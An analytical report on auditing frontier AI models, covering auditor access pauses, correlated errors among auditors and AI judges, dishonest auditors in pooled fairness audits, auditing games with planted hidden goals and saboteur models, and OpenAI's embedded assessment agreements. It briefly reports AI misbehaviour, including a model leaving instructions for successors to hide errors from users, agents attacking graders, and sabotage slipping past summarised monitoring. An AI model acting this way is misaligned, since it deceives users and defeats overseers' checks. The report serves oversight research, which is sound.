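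The developer won't always know immediately how far a problem extends. A reasonable procedure would pause the affected run first, then every test that shares the suspected fault, such as the same sandbox supplier or open internet access. C's question set, which uses no tools or sandbox, should rarely have to stop. OpenAI already has a similar rule for its internal work. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security. If the cause is unknown and the danger serious, a general stop is still sensible, but the developer should set a deadline for either clearing each auditor to resume or explaining why it can't.

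One drawback of narrow suspensions is that an auditor that expects to be the only one punished has a reason to report an accident late or understate it. Access agreements could weaken this incentive by promising that an auditor that reports promptly and fixes the fault can return on the same terms as everyone else.

The terms for restarting are much easier to settle before an accident than after one. Anthropic's new practices could serve as a checklist, with partners who can show they already meet them returning first. OpenAI's decision to move safety work ahead of other work is a useful precedent for the order of restart. The agreement should also state who decides, how quickly they must respond and how many days the auditor gets back. Extra days help little if the model is already on sale, so the developer would have to delay the release or publicly disclose which tests the suspension cut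 short.

### Records that would settle how often it happens

One well-documented pause can't show whether blocking is common. To find out, developers and auditors would need to record a few facts about every access window:

- what the auditor asked for, including the dates, model version, quota and staff help, and what it got
- when access stopped or slowed, and when it returned
- the cause, with separate entries for another auditor's use, another auditor's incident, the developer's own work, a technical fault and a government request
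- which other auditors were active at the time
- whether the auditor got the lost time back before release, and which tests it dropped

The records have to include access windows in which nothing went wrong, and requests that the developer refused or postponed at the start. Suppose nine auditors have five days each, for a total of 45 auditor-days, and lose three of those days, one of them because of another auditor. Blocking by other auditors then removed about 2% of the access granted. If the developer also turned away a tenth auditor because the service was full, that figure would leave out the most serious case.

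Developers have the server logs, and auditors know when their work stopped, so each could check the other's account of the lost time. Developers could publish the total time lost to each cause in a system card without revealing anything about the tests. Over a few releases, the totals would show whether auditors lose more time to each other or to the developer's schedule.

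## Do several auditors find more than one, and should they coordinate?

Every extra auditor uses quota and staff time and reduces the developer's security margin, so it matters how much that auditor is likely to find. Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and each auditor has a 40% chance of finding it. Three independent auditors all miss it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so at least one finds it with probability 0.784.

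But suppose that half the time all three auditors get the same result, for example because they use the same tool, which either exposes this flaw or doesn't. In those cases three auditors do no better than one, and the overall chance of finding the flaw is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 0.592.

| Number of auditors | Chance that someone finds the flaw if they are independent | Chance if they share one outcome half the time |
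|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 78% | 59% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% |

If auditors share the same outcome half the time, the chance that at least one finds the flaw can never exceed 70%, because they all miss it together 30% of the time (half of each auditor's 60% chance of missing it). The second auditor still adds 12 percentage points, so even a fairly similar auditor is worth having if giving it access is not much of a burden.

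When a service is crowded, giving one auditor access leaves less for the others. Suppose a single auditor with the full quota has a 40% chance of success, and each unit of testing has the same independent chance of succeeding. If three auditors split that quota equally, each has about a 16% chance (1 − 0.6^(1/3)), and together they have the same 40% chance as the single auditor. Splitting the quota helps only if the auditors search in different ways. They usually do to some extent, and a single auditor with a large quota eventually runs out of new ideas.

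More auditors also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw, at least one of three does so about 14% of the time. False alarms matter little for jailbreaks, which anyone can rerun, but a mistaken claim that a model is deceptive takes much longer to check.

### Why auditors miss the same flaws

Two auditors with separate staff and contracts can still miss the same flaw because they have the same access. If three auditors can only send prompts, all three will probably miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody would guess, and a fourth with the same access probably will too. Auditors' results are also correlated if they test the same faulty snapshot, or if their agents find material that the other auditors' agents left online.

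Some flaws are hard to find. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) borrows this point from software engineering. Knight and Leveson studied 27 versions of a program, all written independently to one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are difficult for every version, even when the versions share no code.

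The best measurements of shared errors are for AI judges, the models auditors use to grade answers or transcripts when there are too many for people to read. The correction for connected test runs also applies to judges, with ρ as the average correlation between their errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), that correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there.

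Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Neither the model family, the prompt style nor the random seed used in training was enough to explain their shared errors. Model family made a noticeable difference on one dataset, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

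These judges graded benchmark items, so the figures may not apply to the long transcripts of a frontier audit. They still suggest that if A and C get the same verdict from AI graders, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Having people check a sample of the transcripts would probably add more than another AI grader.

### A protocol that grades shared components

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, published in September 2026, is for audits of AI agents, including those in which another AI does much of the checking. They use "substrate" to mean the technical parts a system depends on, such as its underlying model, tools, safeguards and hosting. An auditor with the same substrate as the system it examines is likely to have the same blind spots. The protocol grades this from 0 to 3.

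| Grade | What the auditor shares with the audited system |
|---|---|
| 0 | The same model family and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider; the model family, company and tools are different |
| 3 | No AI component and no route for the data, and others can verify this |

An auditor that doesn't disclose what it uses gets at most grade 1. The protocol also grades who controls the auditor and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that someone who wants an undeserved good verdict needs to defeat only one of them.

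Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering to explain why adding similar auditors soon stops helping. Let γ be the probability that a shared component makes every auditor miss a fault, and q the probability that an auditor misses it for some other reason. The probability that k auditors all miss the fault is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but γ stays the same, so the probability can't fall below γ. For auditors who each miss 10% of faults, Ghanem and Al-Bander put this floor at 9% for grade 0, 7% for grade 1, 4.6% for grade 2 and 0.5% for grade 3. The probability gets close to the floor with three or four auditors.

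They assumed most of these values instead of measuring them. They derived the 4.6% from a panel of nine AI judges, apparently the one described above, and acknowledge that it is the highest floor the data allow. The same correlation between pairs of judges is also consistent with no floor, if faults differ in difficulty. In that case, nine auditors would all miss only 0.94% of faults instead of 4.64%. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to give at least three auditors the same faults and record which ones all of them missed.

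The protocol compares each auditor with the audited system, but not with the other auditors. Suppose auditors A and C test an Anthropic model and both use the same Google model as a grader. Neither shares a grader with Anthropic, so both could score well under the protocol, but they would probably make many of the same mistakes. Readers could see this overlap if the system card named the grader, harness and question sets that each auditor used.

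### Pooling answers in fairness audits

Auditors who want to estimate an average can gain a lot by pooling their answers. De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied this for fairness audits, which check whether a model favours one group of people over another. In their set-up, m agents test the same model, such as one that a bank uses to approve loans. Each agent studies one attribute with two values, such as gender, and estimates

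D = P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 0)

which is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. The audit has a budget of B queries, and each agent gets an equal share, R = B/m. De Vos and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- No sharing: each agent uses only its own R answers.
- Sharing afterwards: each agent chooses its own queries, and then they all pool the answers.
- Planning together: the agents also agree beforehand which queries to send.

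Pooling works because one answer can serve several estimates. If the agent studying gender asks about a married woman, the agent studying marital status can also use the answer.

Suppose five agents have 200 queries each. An agent working alone can spend 100 queries on each of two groups. If half the answers for each group are yes, the variance of each group's rate is 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. The variance of the difference is the sum, 0.005, so the standard error is √0.005, or about 0.071. Pooling all 1,000 answers, 500 from each group, lowers the standard error to about 0.032. A true gap of 10 percentage points would be only 1.4 standard errors in one agent's data, where it could easily be mistaken for chance, but 3.2 in the pooled data, which is fairly convincing.

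This assumes that the other agents' queries also divide evenly between the two groups. If only 19% of people belong to one group, about 152 of the other agents' 800 queries come from it. With the agent's own 100 queries from each group, the totals are 252 from the smaller group and 748 from the larger one. The standard error is then about 0.036, still roughly half of what the agent would get alone.

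De Vos and colleagues tested the idea on three public datasets:

- Folktables has 5.9 million records and concerns whether people on low incomes have public health insurance.
- ProPublica has 6,172 records and concerns whether people who have committed an offence commit another within two years.
- German Credit has 1,000 records and concerns whether someone is a good credit risk.

They chose five attributes in each and repeated every experiment 300 times. With two agents, collaborating in either way cut the average error by 17.4% to 24.6%. Doubling both groups' samples would cut the standard error by 29% (1 − 1/√2). The actual gain was smaller, probably because the partner's queries didn't divide evenly between the agent's groups.

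Sharing answers afterwards kept reducing the error as the number of agents rose to five. How an agent chose its queries also mattered less. A lone agent did better if it sampled its two groups equally instead of picking people at random, but with five agents this advantage had nearly disappeared, because most of the pooled answers came from the others.

### When planning together hurts

In the joint plan that caused trouble, the agents divided the population into every combination of their attributes and gave each combination the same number of queries. Two attributes make four combinations, but five make 32. If Folktables' attributes are independent, its largest combination contains about 17% of the people but gets only about 3% of the queries. The agents then learn a lot about rare combinations that barely affect the average and too little about the common ones.

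The cost is fairly easy to calculate for the overall approval rate, if that rate is much the same in every combination. Compared with a random sample of the same size, equal allocation multiplies the variance by

2(p² + (1 − p)²)

for each attribute, where p is the share of people in one of its two groups. An even split gives 1 and costs nothing, but an 85:15 split gives 1.49. With the shares that de Vos and colleagues report for Folktables, the variance is about 1.1 times as large with gender and marital status alone, and 2.5 times as large with all five attributes.

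A larger team also has more queries, which at first outweighs this drawback. In the experiments, the error fell as the team grew from two agents to four. Adding a fifth either barely reduced the error or increased it, most clearly on Folktables.

This is a warning about equal allocation, and joint planning can still work well. Basing each combination's share on its size and on how much its answers vary always helped, but it requires the agents to know in advance much of what the audit is meant to discover. Sharing afterwards was nearly as accurate and didn't need that knowledge.

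The study's assumptions limit how far its results apply to frontier models. Each attribute and decision had only two possible values, and the theory treats the attributes as independent. De Vos and colleagues used the outcomes recorded in the datasets as the model's answers instead of querying a model. All the agents used the same strategy and belonged to one auditor. Frontier auditors often have much less to pool, since A's software tasks give C almost no information about biology. Pooling would be more useful if several institutes wanted related averages, such as how often the same safeguards refuse harmless requests in different languages.

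### A dishonest auditor in the pool

Agents with one owner have no reason to lie to each other, but an auditor in a shared pool may be working for the developer. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 honest auditors joined by one dishonest auditor acting on the developer's behalf. The auditors keep their queries private and report only how many they sent about each group in each round and how many got a positive answer. They then add up the counts and pass the model as fair if the groups' rates of positive answers differ by no more than 5 percentage points.

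The dishonest auditor invents counts that push the total gap towards zero, so it doesn't have to query the model. Each false report looks plausible on its own, because an honest auditor with unusual questions could have sent the same numbers.

In the main tests, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and its guesses differed by gender. Biswas and colleagues also tried a defence they call Auditopus.

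| True gap between the groups | Unfair model passed, one dishonest auditor, no defence | Unfair model passed, with defence (average for 1 to 19 dishonest auditors) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 5% of runs | 0% |
| 15 points | 40% | 0% |
| 6 points | 100% | 9% |

Without a defence, two dishonest auditors were enough to get even the most unfair model passed every time. Some of their power probably comes from the set-up. The two larger gaps involve about 95,000 biographies, which 20 auditors asking 300 questions each per round would use up in about 16 rounds on average. The audit could last 150 rounds, and an auditor that invents its results never runs out of questions.

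Taking the median or discarding extreme reports is a poor defence against dishonest auditors when the honest ones ask very different questions, because honest results then look extreme too. Even when every auditor was honest, using the median classed the model with a 15-point gap as fair in 15% of runs.

Auditopus compares each auditor with its own earlier reports. An honest auditor who draws questions at random from a fixed set should get similar rates from one round to the next, but this attacker keeps changing its numbers to cancel out the honest reports. Each new report gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², where S is its distance from the auditor's past reports in standard deviations, capped at eight, so a report two standard deviations away counts for a ninth of its normal weight. With 1 to 19 dishonest auditors, an unfair model passed in 3% of runs on average, compared with 97% without the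 defence.

A dishonest auditor could avoid suspicion by telling the same lie in every round. Biswas and colleagues argue that it could then no longer adjust to the honest reports. That seems optimistic, because a developer can measure its own model's gap beforehand and tell the auditor which fixed lie would hide it.

A dishonest auditor can shift an average with false reports but can't disprove a jailbreak that works. If one auditor gets the model to give dangerous instructions, another's report of 10,000 failed attempts doesn't change that finding, and a third auditor can run the attack to check it. Auditors who pool only totals therefore need some protection against false reports, whereas those who exchange reproducible findings can check each other.

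### Auditing games

To measure how many hidden flaws several auditors would find, researchers have to know which flaws the model has. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular problem, and auditors who don't know what it is try to uncover it. In 2025, Anthropic ran such a game with human research teams, using a model trained to have a goal and keep it secret.

Such a game can show that people are able to find a planted goal, but it reveals little about how many teams a developer should invite. As Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains, people can't play again once they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics.

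Anthropic therefore repeated the game with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. An agent could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside the model. Agents needed those tools and a search of the training data to succeed. An agent working alone tended to fixate on its first ideas and found the hidden goal 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

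This is fairly direct evidence that several investigators can find more than one can, but the gain was modest for the effort. If the agents had been independent and the combining step had always recognised the right answer, four of them would have reached about 43% (1 − 0.87⁴). In its summary, Anthropic says only that it used "many" agents, which presumably means more than four. The agents may have made the same mistakes, which would be unsurprising for copies of one system, or the combining step may have lost some correct answers. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

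*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country. An automated investigator's success varied greatly with how the behaviour had been trained into the model, and was higher when the training used documents about the behaviour than when it used demonstrations of it. Assuming a single 40% chance for every flaw is therefore a simplification. Some flaws are easy for almost any auditor to find and others are hard for all of them, which makes auditors' results more alike even if they share no tools.

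AuditBench could also help test the value of extra auditors. Several organisations could investigate the same models with their own methods and record which behaviours each one found. Repeating this with a fixed total quota would show whether three auditors with a third of the quota each do better than one auditor with all of it.

Combining results can hide a problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an automated agent five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Together, the human and the agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had noticed clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

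The same could easily happen to auditors who exchange only summaries. They should also exchange their most worrying transcripts, with sensitive details removed where necessary, and have a person read them.

### What to share before reporting

Auditors have most to gain from sharing plans when they are looking for different things. A, B and C could tell each other which risks they intend to test, which model version they need and when they expect to send the most traffic. They would be less likely to repeat each other's work by accident and more likely to notice a risk that nobody is covering. They needn't reveal their detailed methods or agree on a common one. They should avoid giving every topic equal time just because it seems fair.

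If several auditors are estimating the same average, they can choose their own questions and share only the results. Each should decide how to score the answers before seeing the others' results. They should share counts as well as percentages, so that an auditor with 50 answers doesn't have as much influence as one with 5,000. Also sharing a few complete transcripts would help them find each other's scoring mistakes or invented results.

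When a release decision depends on a second opinion, the auditors should not share methods or results until both have finished. An auditor who knows what the other found may look in the same places and stop once it has confirmed the finding. The AI agents tend to fixate on early ideas, which makes this risk more plausible, although people may behave differently.

Working separately also lets auditors estimate how much they have missed. Suppose B finds 20 distinct ways past the safeguards, another auditor finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. If they searched independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, there are probably about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 in total. They have found 25 between them, which leaves about five. If both tend to find the same easy weaknesses, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low, so five is better treated as a minimum. If B had shared its list at the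 start, the overlap would be almost useless for estimating what remains.

In a ten-day window, the auditors could work separately for seven days and use the last three to investigate their disagreements. To prevent anyone from quietly changing a finding after seeing the others' work, each could first give a dated copy of their findings to someone the others trust.

Auditors shouldn't wait until day seven to report an immediate danger, such as an open internet connection in a shared sandbox. An early warning would spoil some of the comparison, but preventing another break-in matters more.

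## Are auditors independent if the developer grants their access?

Comparing auditors' findings helps only if each auditor was free to publish findings the developer disliked. Most auditors of frontier models need the developer's permission to start and its help during the audit, and they often need its consent to publish. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are a good case for judging how much this matters, because Apollo and Transluce described their terms in some detail.

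### Four agreements with different terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out shared protocols on matters such as conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but the agreements differ a good deal. METR's covers a single run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. In the table, "not listed" means OpenAI's description of that agreement doesn't mention the item.

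| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | What happens inside models during training |
| Length | Four months, with six people | Not listed | Six weeks from early December | Not listed |
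| Models and records | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Contact with staff | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Not listed | People OpenAI approves beforehand | Not listed |
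| Payment | Not listed | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not listed |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | One report, on released models only | Some findings as the work goes on |
| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |

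Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has already seen similar behavior during training, when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can read reasoning and rewards from training runs and send its own questions to intermediate checkpoints, but only for the models, periods and claims it has agreed with OpenAI.

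METR seems to have the most freedom within its subject. It sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments, according to the passages of OpenAI's post that thezvi reprinted. METR and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, this one of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of what happens when the auditor and developer disagree. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusal affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who comes on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality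 and conflicts of interest.

Unlike the other auditors, Goodfire sells its tools to AI developers, and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had recently looked into buying the company. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's valuation that February, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report on the same story. Goodfire's managers apparently thought they could earn more in the long run by staying independent and selling to several developers.

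Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, put $1 million into Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, calls for disclosure of such stakes. At February's valuation of $1.25 billion, $1 million would buy only 0.08% of the company, so the stake is probably a much weaker influence than the prospect of OpenAI becoming a customer or buying the company. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to expert help than to an independent check, so there are probably three independent assessors rather than four.

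### What the four scopes leave out

Giving each assessor a different subject should avoid some duplicated work, but they will still have to wait for the same engineers. Apollo and METR both need checkpoints and monitoring records, and Apollo and Transluce both need time with researchers.

The gaps in scope are a bigger concern. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Transluce won't examine how test results influence decisions to release a model until a follow-up in early 2027.

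METR, Apollo and Transluce could all do excellent work and still miss misbehaviour by an OpenAI model. Suppose an agent in one of OpenAI's smaller training runs learns to attack the software that grades it. METR wouldn't see this, because its agreement covers only the largest run. Apollo would see it only if OpenAI had included that model and period in the agreed scope. Transluce might find that OpenAI's tests are poor at catching such behaviour, but wouldn't necessarily learn that it had occurred.

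Some gaps also fall between the assessors' subjects. If METR finds that a model hides its mistakes, the next question would be whether OpenAI's tests had caught this, which is Transluce's subject. Transluce's published terms don't provide for exchanging findings with the other assessors, but they do give the Safety and Security Committee the complete, unredacted report. If the committee received the same from every assessor, it could combine the findings, but it would be the only body outside OpenAI's management able to do so. It would be better to let the assessors exchange drafts once each has reached its own conclusions, under the confidentiality rules they have already accepted.

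### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that his company would do the same. OpenAI linked the new programme to its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi noted that the company's post didn't mention Altman's pledge. Transluce says that its access in the pilot is "not comparable" to an employee's.

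Much of the critics' case in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* comes from Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale. She objected that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts an Apollo assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

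The missing messages matter because assessors can only ask for records they know about. An employee's message to a colleague that "the monitor was down again last night" reveals a problem that may not appear in any formal document. A developer has legitimate reasons to withhold a full message archive, which would contain private conversations and unrelated business plans. But it could address much of this concern by letting assessors search only the channels used by the safety and training teams.

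Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that a truly independent investigation would not let the company dictate different terms to each assessor. That seems too strong, because a study of training needs different records from a study of tests. Different terms on publication are harder to justify. If Apollo has a written promise that OpenAI won't redact a finding for being unfavourable, there is no obvious reason to give other assessors less.

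OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can obtain statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That description fits intermediate checkpoints and raw reasoning, which outside testers have seldom had. The pilots are a real improvement on a few days with a finished model, but they fall well short of what Altman promised.

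Apollo's case shows how little bargaining power an assessor has. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It pointed out that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a restricted version of this access from OpenAI, calling it an ambitious first step. This was probably the right decision, because refusing would have left nobody from Apollo inside OpenAI. But OpenAI was able to get an assessor's agreement while offering less than the assessor had publicly described as necessary.

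### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the attack.

The reason for the dismissals is in dispute. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi doesn't take a view on whether that was justified. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treated the dismissals as showing what can go wrong when companies do so. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so he already had a position. None of these accounts establishes what the three shared or whether they broke a rule.

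The former employees have been clearer about the agreements. Korbak called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni's account of the negotiations fits the terms that Apollo and Transluce later published, although people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly.

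Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. Assessors rely on employees to explain strange log entries or mention datasets the assessors haven't heard of. Someone who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over an outside collaboration may answer only the exact question, or ask a lawyer first. thezvi calls this a potential chilling effect, and "potential" is accurate because nobody has shown that employees are holding back.

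A company could reduce the risk by telling employees in writing what they may discuss with assessors and promising not to punish honest mistakes within those limits. Apollo's terms also help a little when OpenAI won't formally attest to something an employee has said. Apollo may report the refusal publicly and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would at least learn that something was missing.

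### Publication terms in practice

METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on independence. It had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information. OpenAI gave METR broad access: the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

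A right of approval is stronger than a right of redaction because it lets the company hold up the whole text, not just remove certain passages. A delay of two weeks may be enough to push publication past a launch. It is unusual for the communications team to take part, because its job is to protect the company's reputation. A security engineer could better judge whether a paragraph reveals too much about the model.

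None of this shows that OpenAI changed METR's findings. METR was able to report that its main measurement depended heavily on METR's own analytical choices, a finding that does little to promote the model. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI altered a text it approved, and METR's note is valuable mainly because it includes this warning.

The published report of METR's later investigation of Anthropic was redacted, and left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

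Anthropic left an alarming conclusion unredacted, which is evidence against the idea that developers redact only to hide bad news. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report, the company had already crossed one of its own thresholds. But outsiders can't check the reasoning. Someone who doubts that the acceleration will continue would want to see the redacted part about bottlenecks, and has to take METR's word for it. Redaction therefore makes an auditor's reputation more important, and readers would be less likely to believe a new auditor without one.

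The November agreements deal with this partly by letting assessors describe what they can't show. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. Transluce may say whether OpenAI's restrictions had a meaningful effect. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) pointed out that limits on the supporting evidence could still make it hard for others to review how Apollo reached its conclusions.

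The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal models is harder to defend. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. If that model turned out to be deceptive while every released model behaved well, Transluce's public report would contain only the good results, though the Safety and Security Committee would know about the deception. Yet internal use is one of the main reasons for having embedded assessors. OpenAI could withhold the model's name and abilities to protect its product plans and still let Transluce publish a sentence such as "one internal model deceived its users in 12% of tests".

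OpenAI also has an understandable legal reason to be careful. California sued it in the week of the announcement, according to ITPro, and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control. Anything an assessor publishes could be used in that case. But the lawsuit also gives OpenAI more reason to keep damaging evidence out of a report. Somebody other than OpenAI should therefore decide what counts as confidential.

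### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In September, Anthropic chose Accenture, which is due to get the employee-like access that OpenAI's assessors lack. But Accenture also earns money when other companies trust the Anthropic tools it promotes.

An assessor's commercial partnership with the developer matters whoever pays for the assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that a consulting firm charges $1 million for an assessment and earns $50 million a year from helping clients use the developer's products. Even if someone else paid the $1 million, the $50 million would still depend on the developer's reputation. A rule against taking fees from the developer would therefore miss nearly all of the conflict. AEF-1's disclosure rule would miss it too, because it covers ownership by competitors, and the commercial partner here is the developer.

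Accenture has one advantage over the specialists because it has thousands of other clients and could survive without Anthropic, whereas METR can't do much of its work without access to unreleased models. An auditor's independence depends on everything the developer could take away from it, which is mostly access and computing power for METR and mostly other business with the developer for Accenture.

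Embedding several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum has called for, would help if one of them were a nonprofit with the same access as Accenture and no commercial ties. A large difference between its report and Accenture's wouldn't prove that either was biased, but readers would know which findings to examine more closely.

### Competing for the next invitation

Having many auditors may not make any of them more willing to criticise the developer, because the developer can replace a critic if enough other organisations can do the work. Suppose a developer invites four auditors to each release. If only four organisations can do the work, dropping a critic leaves the system card with noticeably fewer auditors. If twelve can, the developer can bring in a competent replacement and truthfully say that it still works with four outside groups. An auditor's place is therefore more secure when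 the developer invites a larger share of the organisations that could do the work.

The pressure would also affect all the auditors at once. Suppose three auditors each notice the same problem, and each has a 30% chance of toning it down. If their reasons are unrelated, all three do so only about 3% of the time (0.3³). If wanting another invitation leads all three to make the same choice, it happens 30% of the time. Readers would then see three mild reports and be reassured by the agreement. The same calculation applies to shared blind spots, except that in that case the auditors miss the problem.

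All of this is inferred from incentives. METR has disclosed that its access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and Balesni described auditors haggling over access, but neither shows that anyone has softened a finding. Some evidence points the other way, since METR published its conclusions about Anthropic while hoping to work with the company again, and Apollo Research has publicly warned that embedded evaluations could achieve little. But softening a report would leave few traces, so the lack of a known case is fairly weak reassurance.

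Researchers could measure the effect with an experiment in which experienced evaluators each write up findings from the same transcripts, supplied by a fictional developer. They would tell a random half of the evaluators that the developer chooses next year's auditors, and the other half that an outside panel does. Independent readers who don't know which group an evaluator was in would rate how serious each report made the problems sound. The experiment would probably underestimate the effect, because the evaluators would not face the pressure of a real relationship with the developer or of salaries that depend on it.

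Another check would use a real audit. The auditor could deposit a dated draft with a neutral party before the developer reads it, and researchers could later compare that draft with the published version. This would reveal changes made during the developer's review, but not anything the auditor had already decided to leave out of the draft.

### Pooled funding and outside selection

Pooled funding would break the link between an auditor's income and the company it audits. Each developer would pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay auditors at rates that don't depend on their findings. The sums look manageable. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would raise $500,000, which is within the rough cost range that *Frontier AI Auditing* gives for its most basic audit. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million, enough to cover a high-assurance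 audit, which might cost several million dollars a year.

Money isn't the main problem, however, for some of the auditors with the best claim to independence. METR and Transluce already decline payment, so a fund would do little to reduce their dependence on OpenAI unless it also bought the computing power that OpenAI now provides. A fund would help firms that rely on fees and could let new auditors grow without first winning a developer as a client, but it wouldn't affect Accenture's other business.

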